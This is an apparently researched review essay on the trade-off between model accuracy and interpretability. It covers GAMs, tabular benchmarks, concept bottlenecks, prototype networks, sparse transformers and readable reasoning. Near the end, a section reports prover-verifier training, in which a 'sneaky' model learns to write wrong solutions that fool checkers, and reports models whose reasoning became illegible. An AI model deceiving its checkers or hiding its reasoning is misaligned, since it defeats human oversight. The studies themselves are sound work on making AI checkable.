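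In Rudin's work on New York City's power grid, the team tried to predict failures such as manhole fires from messy records, some from the 1880s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But power engineers could understand the simple models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem, which improved the predictions significantly. Benchmarks on fixed data don't measure this benefit. A black box trained on the corrected data might have improved as well, though Rudin reports that the most accurate models the team found were sparse ones, with few inputs.

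Companies have little reason to look for accurate interpretable models, because they can charge for predictions from a secret formula but can't easily charge for a rule that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, regulators forbid black boxes when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the proposal would require developers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

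### The 2025 restatement and its limits

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) specifies when the trade-off should disappear. The outcomes must be noisy enough to produce a large Rashomon set, and the simpler class of models must be able to approximate the more complex one well. These conditions exclude most work on images and language, where complex neural networks dominate. In such tasks the input largely determines the answer, as when a photograph of a chair always shows a chair.

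Rudin also defines simplicity more broadly than Breiman did, including GAMs and decision trees optimised as a whole by a program. Rudin argues that the B Breiman gave trees for prediction was really a grade for CART, a 1984 algorithm that builds trees by rules of thumb and can miss better ones. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, had made a similar objection in a comment on Breiman's paper. Hoadley found that models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well on test data, and that an interpretable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman called this an exception, while Rudin considers it the norm.

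Rudin's conditions may not hold even for tabular data. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for a GAM, and the paper interprets its results as inconclusive evidence against Rudin's position. A small average loss can also come mainly from a few difficult cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) compares interpretable rules with the boosting program XGBoost for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. The rules added almost no loss where two interpretable models both certified the decision. Kidneys that only one of them certified made up 14.2% of the test set but accounted for about two-thirds of the added loss.

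### Finding the simple model

A good simple model may exist and still be very hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. Even if such a rule classifies the data perfectly, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a good rule in that form unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most theorists doubt. The problem becomes manageable if the algorithm can instead express the rule as a long list of clauses that must all hold, where each clause is an "or" of three conditions. But with 46 yes-or-no inputs there are 92³, or 778,688, possible clauses, so a person might be unable to read the result. Learning the short form takes fewer training cases but far more computation.

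In practice, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that GOSDT, a program that searches for the best small decision tree, took up to a hundred times as long as ordinary tree building. EBMs also needed a lot of computation to train. Rudin replies that programs now find accurate, sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even on large datasets. Both can be true, because ordinary trees are so quick to build that a hundred times as long can still be seconds or minutes. Listing every tree in a Rashomon set is much harder, and Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) write in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* that it still takes immense memory and time. Their approximate method reduces both by orders of magnitude and regularly recovers almost the whole set.

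Expert labour is harder to automate. Specialists have to decide what makes a model interpretable in their field and help construct meaningful inputs. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand, adding and removing inputs and rounding the scores, before an optimisation program helped. Rudin concedes that many organisations have no analysts trained for this work, but considers the expense smaller than the damage a flawed model could do in a high-stakes decision. The difficulty also affects the proposed ban on black boxes, because failing to find an equally accurate interpretable model does not prove that none exists.

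### Technique or ethics

The philosopher Justin Biddle holds that developers need moral or social values to decide how much accuracy to give up for interpretability. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, reply that better technique or a clearer purpose can often settle the question. They see a real trade-off only if developers cannot achieve both aims and neither option is clearly better. They know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability conflict in general, whereas mathematicians have proved that certain measures of fairness conflict with each other. The argument that interpretable models form a smaller class does not prove a general conflict, since it is compatible with almost any result on new data.

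When an interpretable model is as accurate as a black box, developers can have both accuracy and interpretability. Grote and Buchholz illustrate this with COMPAS, which they describe as a complex machine learning model, although Rudin denies that it is one. In other cases, the model's purpose determines which should take priority. Grote and Buchholz think accuracy should come first for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, because biologists use it to generate hypotheses that laboratories can test.

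But choosing the purpose can be a moral decision. In diagnosis from medical images, Grote and Buchholz want accuracy because errors harm patients, and interpretability because physicians need to know when to distrust the model. They favour neural networks with built-in medical knowledge, and report that one such network for mammograms is almost as accurate as the best available. A hospital would still have to decide how many extra errors to accept for a model its physicians can check. Grote and Buchholz concede that some cases may have no purely technical solution.

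## How large is the accuracy gap on tabular data?

Interpretable models have their best chance of matching black boxes on tabular data, and the size of the remaining gap depends largely on which black box they are compared with. Good generalized additive models (GAMs) come close to boosted decision trees, long the standard choice for tabular data. GAMs fall much further behind tabular foundation models, a newer kind of neural network that now leads the rankings.

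### GAMs and conventional methods

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine learning models on twenty tabular datasets. In 68,500 runs, they tried many settings for each model and used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data.

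The claim that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is fairly modest. A strict trade-off would mean that the more interpretable model always predicts less well, so a few datasets on which a GAM is more accurate are enough to refute it, though black-box models could still be more accurate on average.

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared nine GAM algorithms with a random forest and a version of XGBoost on ten datasets from fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and finance. XGBoost, the EBM and a variant of the EBM performed best on average, and the four most accurate GAM algorithms differed by less than 0.2% in average AUC. However, the researchers limited XGBoost to trees of depth three, which can combine at most three inputs each, so it may not have been the strongest black box available.

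### Choosing among interpretable models

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. It tests nine methods on 137 regression problems, where the outcome is a number, and seven on 79 classification problems with a yes-or-no outcome. The results show how much accuracy an analyst can lose by picking the wrong type of interpretable model, but they don't measure the gap to black boxes because the paper ranks interpretable models only against one another.

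The ranking was stable in regression. EBMs came first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Plain linear models were near the bottom. Almost all differences between pairs of methods were statistically significant, but not the difference between EBMs and symbolic regression, so a formula of a few terms can predict about as well as an EBM's set of curves. The same methods still ranked highest when the researchers removed a quarter of the range of outcomes from the training data and tested the models on that quarter.

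For classification, EBMs kept a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the inputs as unrelated within each class, did badly, but the other methods had overlapping results, so there was no such ranking. The researchers also tried to predict which of two methods would do better from properties of the dataset, such as its size and how much the classes overlap, but this worked only for regression. The methods could still differ noticeably on any one dataset, so a lender who wants an interpretable model to predict who will repay has to try several.

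Sparse models had other drawbacks. GOSDT trained far more slowly than the ordinary decision-tree method and was slightly less accurate, although its trees were much smaller. Symbolic regression did very well on small datasets but ranked lower as datasets grew, and more training time did not help. Its formulas stayed short even when there was plenty of data, and the researchers suspect that the rule for selecting them penalised length too heavily.

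### Tabular foundation models

An EBM or a boosted-tree program starts from nothing on each new dataset and fits a model to it. A tabular foundation model arrives already trained, usually on synthetic tables. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, describe how they make such tables:

1. A program draws a random graph of causes and effects and computes the value at each point of the graph as a random function of the values that feed into it.
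2. It turns some of these points into input columns and one into the outcome, and leaves others out, much as a real dataset lacks some of the causes.
3. The network sees the outcomes in some rows and learns to predict them in the remaining rows. The first stage of training has 500,000 steps with a batch of 64 such tables at each step.

To make predictions on real data, the user gives the network the training rows with their outcomes, along with the new cases. The network then predicts the outcomes of the new cases without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and language models do something similar when a prompt contains worked examples.

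These networks are black boxes. TabPFN-3.5, a model from the company Prior Labs, has 220 million parameters, and its output for one patient can depend on every row of the training data. Cheng and colleagues cite research by Biloš and colleagues, who found that foundation models of different designs all end in a fairly simple step, in which the training rows most similar to the new case determine the prediction. This finding helps researchers understand the models in general, but a doctor would still have no easy way to check what the network treats as similar.

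Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes foundation models as the strongest predictors on standard tabular benchmarks, ahead of boosted trees. The most accurate version of TabPFN-3.5 beat the best conventional method on 96% of the test splits in TabArena, one of these benchmarks.

### The TabArena leaderboard

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a public leaderboard to which developers keep adding methods. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept only 51. They excluded, among others, duplicates, tables generated by a formula, data with quality problems, and datasets with fewer than 500 or more than 250,000 training rows. The leaderboard includes EBMs with a range of settings agreed with the developers of the EBM software, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the EBMs' position.

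Methods receive an Elo rating, as chess players do. Each pair of methods competes on each dataset, and the one with the lower error wins. If method A is rated d points above method B, its expected win rate is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss, or a 91% win rate. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition.

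In October 2026 the leaderboard had 99 entries, many of them the same method with different settings. The table gives leaderboard results reported by Cheng and colleagues. "Improvability" is the average percentage, across datasets, by which a method's error would fall if the user switched to the best method for each dataset, so lower is better.

| Method | Readable by a person? | Elo | Improvability, all 51 datasets | 13 regression datasets | 38 classification datasets |
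|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | Yes | 988 | 33.8% | 38.7% | 32.1% |
| EBM | Yes, with effort | 1,254 | 20.6% | 16.4% | 22.1% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 1,411 | 17.1% | 10.6% | 19.3% |
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | No | 1,948 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | No | 1,957 | 4.4% | 0.7% | 5.7% |

The linear models, the EBM and LightGBM are "tuned and ensembled", which means that TabArena tries the default settings and 200 random alternatives, then combines the resulting models in a weighted average. The foundation models use their default settings.

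LightGBM is 156 points ahead of the EBM, so it should win on about 71% of datasets. Kumo-Tabular is 703 points ahead of the EBM and should win on about 98%.

Elo measures how often a method wins but not by how much. A model that is slightly better on every dataset has a win rate of 100%. Of the two foundation models in the table, for example, Kumo-Tabular has the higher Elo rating, but LimiX-2 is closer to the best result on average.

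On improvability, the EBM is much closer to LightGBM than to the foundation models. Switching to the best method would leave 79.4% of the EBM's error and 82.9% of LightGBM's. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.96, so LightGBM's error is about 4% lower than the EBM's. By the same calculation, Kumo-Tabular's error is about 17% lower than the EBM's. These estimates are rough because percentages averaged over many datasets don't convert exactly to a ratio of errors.

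Suppose an EBM has an AUC of 0.860, which is 0.140 short of perfect. If that shortfall is the error, a 4% reduction raises the AUC to 0.866 and a 17% reduction raises it to 0.884. The second gain is about as large as neural networks' lead over logistic regression in the pneumonia data. But percentages can make a small difference look large. If a model already has an AUC of 0.990, a 20% cut in its error raises it only to 0.992.

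The gap between EBMs and boosted trees is larger in regression than in classification. LightGBM leads EBMs by 365 Elo points in regression (an expected win rate of 89%) and by 114 in classification (66%). The regression figure is quite uncertain because it comes from only 13 datasets. One possible reason for the difference is that yes-or-no outcomes in fields such as medicine and lending are often noisy, and noise favours simple models.

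Tuning and ensembling also account for much of the gap. *InterpretML* (2019), the paper on the software that includes the EBM, described EBMs as comparable with random forests and XGBoost when all models were trained with default settings. This is still roughly true on TabArena, where the EBM with default settings is rated 1,192, against 1,184 for LightGBM, 1,209 for XGBoost and 1,000 for the random forest. Tuning and ensembling add 227 points to LightGBM's rating but only 63 to the EBM's.

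Ensembling also makes the EBM harder to read. Even with default settings, TabArena trains eight copies of the model on different parts of the data and combines them. For a numerical outcome, the average of several additive models is itself additive, so an analyst can still plot its curves. For probabilities, this is true only if the program averages the models' scores before converting them to probabilities. Combining models that use different pairs of inputs also adds more surfaces to inspect. The EBM rated 1,254 is therefore probably less readable than a single EBM.

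The leaderboard may also exaggerate the advantage of foundation models in practice. TabArena includes only datasets for which a random split into training and test rows makes sense. But a hospital that buys a model usually applies it to later patients, and often to patients from a different population. BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets, includes such cases. Kumo-Tabular's expected win rate over LightGBM is 83% on BeyondArena, compared with 96% on TabArena, based on the ratings that Cheng and colleagues report. Prior Labs found that tuned conventional neural networks remained ahead of TabPFN-3.5 on BeyondArena's large datasets and on those that test a model on later periods or unfamiliar groups, although the lead disappeared without the largest tables. BeyondArena does not rank any EBM, so it does not directly measure the gap for GAMs under these conditions.

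### Where additive models fail

Averages over many datasets hide the cases in which a GAM fails badly. Koike tested several additive models on six datasets, including one with 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals and 13 inputs. On that dataset, an EBM with only single-input curves had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 99.8 rentals. When it could also use pairs of inputs, the error fell to 49.4.

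The time of day probably explains much of this. On working days many people cycle to work in the morning, while at weekends they tend to ride in the early afternoon. Suppose the average numbers of rentals are as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Working day | Weekend |
|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 400 | 100 |
| 2 p.m. | 200 | 400 |

A model with one curve for the hour and another for the type of day must add the same amount for 8 a.m. on every day. The overall average is 275. Averaged over both types of day, 8 a.m. is 25 below this and 2 p.m. is 25 above. Averaged over both hours, working days are 25 above and weekends are 25 below. The best additive prediction for 8 a.m. on a working day is therefore 275 − 25 + 25 = 275, which is 125 too low. The other three predictions are also wrong by 125, and more data would not reduce these errors. A single surface for hour and type of day eliminates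 them.

An ordinary decision tree, which can combine inputs freely, had an error of 58.6 on the real data. This was much lower than the single-input EBM's error, even though single trees are usually weak predictors.

The other five datasets gave no comparable result. Adding pairs reduced the EBM's error by 16% on California house prices and by about 4% on white wine ratings. On the three classification datasets, AUC rose by 0.008 or less. An analyst can check for this problem by fitting an EBM with and without pairs. A large difference means that the single curves leave out something important. But an EBM with pairs still can't fully represent a pattern that depends on three inputs at once, because it only adds together functions of one or two inputs.

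### Narrowing the gap or accepting it

A developer who wants both the accuracy of a foundation model and the readability of a GAM can try distillation, which means training the GAM on the foundation model's predictions instead of on the recorded outcomes. The predictions can be much less noisy than the outcomes, which makes it easier for the GAM to learn its curves. If a patient's true risk of death is 30%, the recorded outcome is still either death or survival, and its average squared distance from the true risk is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the foundation model estimates the risk at 27%, the squared distance is 0.0009. The developer can also generate artificial patients and label them with the foundation model's predictions.

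Distillation can lower the part of the error that comes from limited data, but not the part that comes from the form of the model. In the bicycle example, a GAM with single curves would still be wrong by 125 even if it learned from a perfect teacher. A GAM would also learn any mistakes its teacher made. A foundation model trained on the pneumonia records would probably pass on the asthma pattern, though an analyst could still find and correct it in the GAM. If a hospital uses only the GAM, nobody needs to explain the foundation model.

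Another objection to the leaderboard is that many of the gaps are too small to affect decisions. If a hospital admits every patient with a predicted risk above 10%, switching models changes the decision only for patients whose two predictions fall on opposite sides of that threshold. Small differences in accuracy can also be smaller than the variation between test samples. On Titanic passenger data, Koike's EBM had an AUC of 0.857 without pairwise interactions and 0.865 with them, but both figures varied by about 0.04 between test samples.

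This argument is much stronger for boosted trees than for the leading foundation models, whose errors are about 17% lower than the EBM's on average. Its strength also depends on how many people a system affects. If two models disagree on 1% of a million loan applications, 10,000 people receive a different decision. The disagreements may also be concentrated among difficult cases, as the added loss was in the kidney allocation study. Leaderboards don't measure any of this, so an organisation would have to run both models on its own cases, count the decisions that differ and find out which model was right.

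### Whether people can read the curves

The comparison assumes that an EBM is readable, which Koike doubts because the surfaces it fits to pairs of inputs are often so jagged. There can also be many surfaces, since the default setting in Koike's tests allowed up to five pairs per input, which means 65 surfaces and 13 curves on the bicycle data.

BAM, Koike's smoother alternative, describes each hill or valley with eight numbers: its height, the two coordinates of its centre, its angle, and its width in four directions. A small version for the Titanic data has three surfaces. For one passenger, they contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. Adding the baseline of −0.010 gives a score of −1.92, which corresponds to a 13% predicted chance of survival.

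With 15 surfaces, BAM had an error of 66.0 on the bicycle data, far lower than that of the single-curve EBM but about a third higher than that of the EBM with pairs. On the other datasets, it performed about as well as single-curve GAMs. So there can be a trade-off among interpretable models even where there is little or none between the best GAM and a boosted-tree model.

The curves may also not be unique. Suppose that two inputs in a medical dataset always rise and fall together. One GAM might add 0.4 to the risk score when the first is high and nothing for the second. Another might add 0.9 for the first and subtract 0.5 for the second. Their predictions are identical, but the second model makes one of the inputs look protective. Real inputs are rarely correlated so perfectly, but strong correlations leave nearly as much freedom. Pair surfaces create a further ambiguity, because for any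 function h,

f₁(x₁) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = [f₁(x₁) + h(x₁)] + [f₁₂(x₁, x₂) − h(x₁)]

An analyst can move part of an effect from the curve to the surface without changing any predictions. The software therefore needs a convention for dividing the effect between the two, and the graphs a person sees depend on that convention.

Different training methods can also learn curves that make different predictions. Statisticians originally built GAMs from splines, which are smooth curves, while EBMs use boosted trees, whose curves can jump. A spline tends to smooth over sudden changes, so an analyst might miss the drop in predicted risk above age 100 in the pneumonia data. A tree-based curve would show the drop, but it can also contain jumps that are only noise. Chang and colleagues found that GAM algorithms sometimes learn different patterns and may contradict one another. The best four differ in accuracy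 by less than 0.2%, so accuracy is little help in choosing between them.

This matters for oversight because, as Chang and colleagues note, GAMs have become a leading tool for auditing models and finding bias in data. A GAM's curves accurately describe that GAM, but one GAM is not enough to establish whether a pattern is in the data, so it is sensible to fit several kinds and look for patterns that appear in all of them. Doing so would not have exposed the asthma pattern as misleading, because that pattern was really in the records.

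## What does it cost to make image and language models readable?

A doctor can judge an additive model's curve for age because age means something on its own. The same method applied to photographs would produce one curve for the brightness of each pixel. None of these curves could help anyone tell a sparrow from a wren, because the bird might be anywhere in the picture. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) explains that swapping two columns of a table loses no information, but rearranging pixels or words does, because they get much of their meaning from their neighbours.

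Adding pairs of inputs does not solve the problem, because an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and a beak involves hundreds of pixels at once. Sparse models do not solve it either. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, ask whether anyone would find an image model interpretable if it used only a few pixels. Text has the same problem, since "good" counts against a film when "not" comes before it. Developers therefore let a neural network process the raw input and try to make some part of that network readable.

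### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model forces a network to describe an image in named concepts before it gives an answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the idea on photographs of 200 bird species:

1. People label the training photographs with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.
2. A neural network learns to give each attribute a score between 0 and 1.
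3. A linear layer predicts the species from those 112 scores alone, with one weight for each attribute and species.

If the network scores the wing colour wrongly, a user can correct the score, and the last step will produce a new prediction. The researchers also trained models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical findings.

| Training method | Bird species misclassified | Typical error in knee grade |
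|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Both parts trained together | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Concepts first, then the linear layer on the predicted scores | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Each part separately, the second on the true labels | 24.0% | 0.435 |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the X-rays, probably because the ten findings cover most of what determines the grade. On the birds it lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, depending on the training method. Training both parts together gave the smallest drop because the network could adjust its attribute scores to help predict the species.

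However, those adjustments can add information to the scores that their names don't describe. Suppose the network gives two birds without red wings scores of 0.10 and 0.30 for "red wings". Both scores mean "no" to a person, but the linear layer can learn that 0.30 indicates a particular species. Researchers call this concept leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that such models encode information beyond the named concepts and that the obvious remedies do not fully prevent it. The sum in a leaky model still shows exactly how the model calculated its prediction, but the labels on the terms are wrong. A user who corrects a score may also delete hidden information that the prediction depended on.

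Some later designs recover accuracy by giving each concept a list of numbers instead of a single score, which leaves more room for leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found substantial leakage in these designs whatever settings they chose. So when a concept model matches an ordinary network's accuracy, part of that accuracy may come from information its users cannot see. Concept models also require labelling, but language models now do much of the work that people once did by hand.

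### Prototype networks

Prototype networks justify a prediction by pointing to similar parts of training images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known version in *This Looks Like That*, also using photographs of birds:

1. A neural network divides the image into a grid of patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers.
2. It compares every patch with ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all, and keeps the best match for each prototype.
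3. A final layer multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to give each species a score.

The similarity between a patch and a prototype is log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where d² is the squared distance between them and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, a close match at d² = 0.1 scores 2.4, while a poor one at d² = 4 scores 0.22. During training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a photograph of that species. The user can then see which patch of the new image resembled which patch of a training photograph.

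The researchers built the method on six standard networks. Accuracy fell by at most 3.5 percentage points, and on two older networks it rose. Combining several prototype networks raised accuracy to 84.8%, but users then had to inspect several sets of prototypes. Rudin and colleagues cite this study, which Rudin coauthored, among others as evidence that image networks can be interpretable without losing accuracy. These results roughly support that claim, though the best single ordinary network was still about two percentage points more accurate than the best single prototype network.

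A greater difficulty is that the network may measure similarity differently from how people judge it. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed that image compression, which people hardly notice, could change the similarity scores considerably. The display shows which patches matched, but not whether they matched on colour, texture or something a person would overlook.

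Prototypes do give users something to edit. Donnelly, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, kept the prototypes fixed and calculated a Rashomon set of final layers. A user who sees that a prototype shows an irrelevant background mark can reject it and immediately get another accurate model that doesn't use it, if the set contains one. Wang and colleagues similarly let a physician edit the curves of the pneumonia model, but the physician could read that whole model. In a prototype network, the part that describes the patches remains a black box.

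### Forcing most connections to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI also tried to make the inside of a language model readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next token (a word or piece of text) in Python code. An ordinary, dense transformer uses nearly every weight, so each unit can affect many others. The researchers instead set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training update. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

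To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

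The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, a second records whether it is single or double, and a later step copies that record to the place where the closing mark belongs. Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake. The model did make that mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction about untested inputs is stronger evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a plausible diagram would be.

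The cost depends on what the developer holds fixed:

| Change | Ability to predict code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | Worse | Smaller |
| Larger total size, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |

A larger model can compensate for some of the lost ability, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think better training methods and software could narrow this gap. For example, many units currently stop working during training and are wasted.

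Part of sparse models' inefficiency is permanent, however. Graphics chips are fast because they move and multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second this way, but only about 60 trillion of any other kind. Scattered nonzero weights don't fit into solid blocks, and even a chip designed for them would need extra space for the wiring that delivers each weight separately. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models will probably never match the leading models. They hope to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and use them to learn what to look for in larger ones.

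Gao and colleagues had not found a way to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), this is still difficult, and training still costs much more than usual. There has been progress in reading the small models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. Human effort is also a limit, since each of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day, even though the tasks were very simple.

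### A language model with named concepts

The company Guide Labs accepted a more limited kind of readability in exchange for scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model with a concept bottleneck just before its output. This diffusion language model fills in hidden tokens in blocks of text instead of always writing from left to right.

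A separate program labelled about 11 billion passages of training text with concepts from a library of 33,732. The model also learned 101,196 concepts that had no names during training. At each position, the transformer produces a list of numbers h, which the bottleneck divides into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the active named concepts, u is the sum of the active unnamed ones, and ε is the remainder. The score for each possible token is a linear function of h, so it divides exactly into the same three parts. In an invented example, a score of 6.0 might consist of 3.5 from named concepts, 1.7 from unnamed ones and 0.8 from the remainder.

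On average, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the score, by absolute size, at the end of the main training. That figure includes both named and unnamed concepts, so the share from concepts that people had defined must be smaller. The rest of the score was hard to remove without losing accuracy. A smaller model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, was about 36% with this remainder and 31% without it. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the remainder eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

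To measure how the bottleneck affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained families of small models with and without it, then fitted curves relating computing power to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They conclude that interpretability adds a small offset that stays fixed as models grow. The concept module's share of parameters falls from about 89% in the smallest models to 4% in Steerling-8B.

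The evidence for the rest of the claim is weaker. The researchers gave the interpretable models more compute than the ordinary ones, so the two groups overlap over only a roughly tenfold range of compute. The interpretable models' loss also fell faster as compute increased, so they would eventually outperform ordinary models if the trend continued. The researchers attribute much of this to the burden that the concept library places on the smallest models, so the trend is a poor guide to larger ones. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest models in the comparison. Its loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the curve, and no 8-billion-parameter version without concepts exists for comparison.

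The available comparison is with other companies' models of similar size, released between 2023 and early 2025. The table gives average scores in percent, before and after training to follow instructions.

| Model | Before (seven tests) | After (six tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
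| LLaDA 8B (also a diffusion model) | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B scored about 11% below the average of the other models before instruction training and about 26% below afterwards. The other models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute, and their data and methods differed, so these gaps may have little to do with interpretability. The scores do show that a language model with a concept bottleneck can be useful at this size, which nobody has shown for weight-sparse transformers.

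Steerling-8B is also much less readable than those transformers. The bottleneck shows which concepts contributed to a token, but the 32 layers that activated those concepts are as opaque as in any other model. Leakage also remains possible. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that also carries information about gender. They measure the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, which increased after instruction training, but this can't detect a named concept with a second meaning.

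Other designs make different compromises. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) applies prototypes to text with PRISM, which divides each token's score among a few prototypes and a remainder, and retrieves the training passages associated with each prototype. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a design intended to make interpretable transformers more efficient.

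### Readable answers

A language model can also write out its reasoning, and people can check that text without knowing anything about the model's weights. The text's legibility is how easily they can check it. An argument can be legible without being faithful to the model's computation, but it may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a solution to a mathematics problem is right.

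Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, found that training can make a language model's solutions harder for people to check. They trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model solved more problems, but people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging its solutions as they had before the training.

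The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to estimate whether a solution is correct, using examples with known answers.
2. In a "helpful" role, the prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. In a "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
4. The verifier trains on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, and the process repeats.

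The helpful prover's solutions remained almost as easy for people to check as the original model's, but it gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. The researchers call this loss a "legibility tax". The sneaky prover learned to write wrong solutions whose errors people often failed to spot, so text that looks easy to check can still mislead. The method also needs problems with known answers, which are plentiful in school mathematics but not in most of the work that people want to supervise.

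Stronger models showed the same problem in the long reasoning they write before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that a model trained mainly to get correct answers wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. When the developers added a reward for keeping to one language, the reasoning became more readable and performance fell slightly. This drop seems much smaller than the one Kirchner and colleagues found, but using one language is a much weaker requirement than being easy to check.

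Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 reasoning models and found that many, though not Anthropic's Claude models, wrote partly unintelligible reasoning followed by a clear answer. Their reasoning was less legible on harder questions. When Jose made one model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%, so the unreadable text apparently helped it answer. Yet when a model attempted the same question repeatedly, its less legible attempts were no more likely to be correct. Illegible reasoning may therefore be partly a by-product of training, in which case developers could remove some of it without reducing accuracy.

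## Can an accurate but opaque model advance scientific understanding?

Scientists can get predictions, hypotheses and explanations from a model. A correct prediction lets them know what will happen. A hypothesis is a statement about the world that they can test without the model. An explanation gives the reason something happens and should also cover cases unlike those in the data. A model can predict well without suggesting any hypothesis, and a hypothesis can pass many tests before anyone can explain it.

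Sequence and Destroy's newsletter article *Why Interpretable Models Outperform Black Boxes in Biology* compares two hypothetical models that predict how tumours respond to treatment. One is 95% accurate but does not show why a tumour will or won't respond, which the article describes as a scientific dead end. The other is 88% accurate but shows that tumours short of oxygen and with few immune cells tend not to respond, so biologists know what to measure next. The argument assumes that people cannot get a hypothesis from an opaque model, but researchers have done so several times, with varying success.

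### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler's description of the planets' orbits as ellipses predicted their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The same law applies to many problems besides orbits.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that learned to predict planetary orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the Newtonian mechanics that explains them. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

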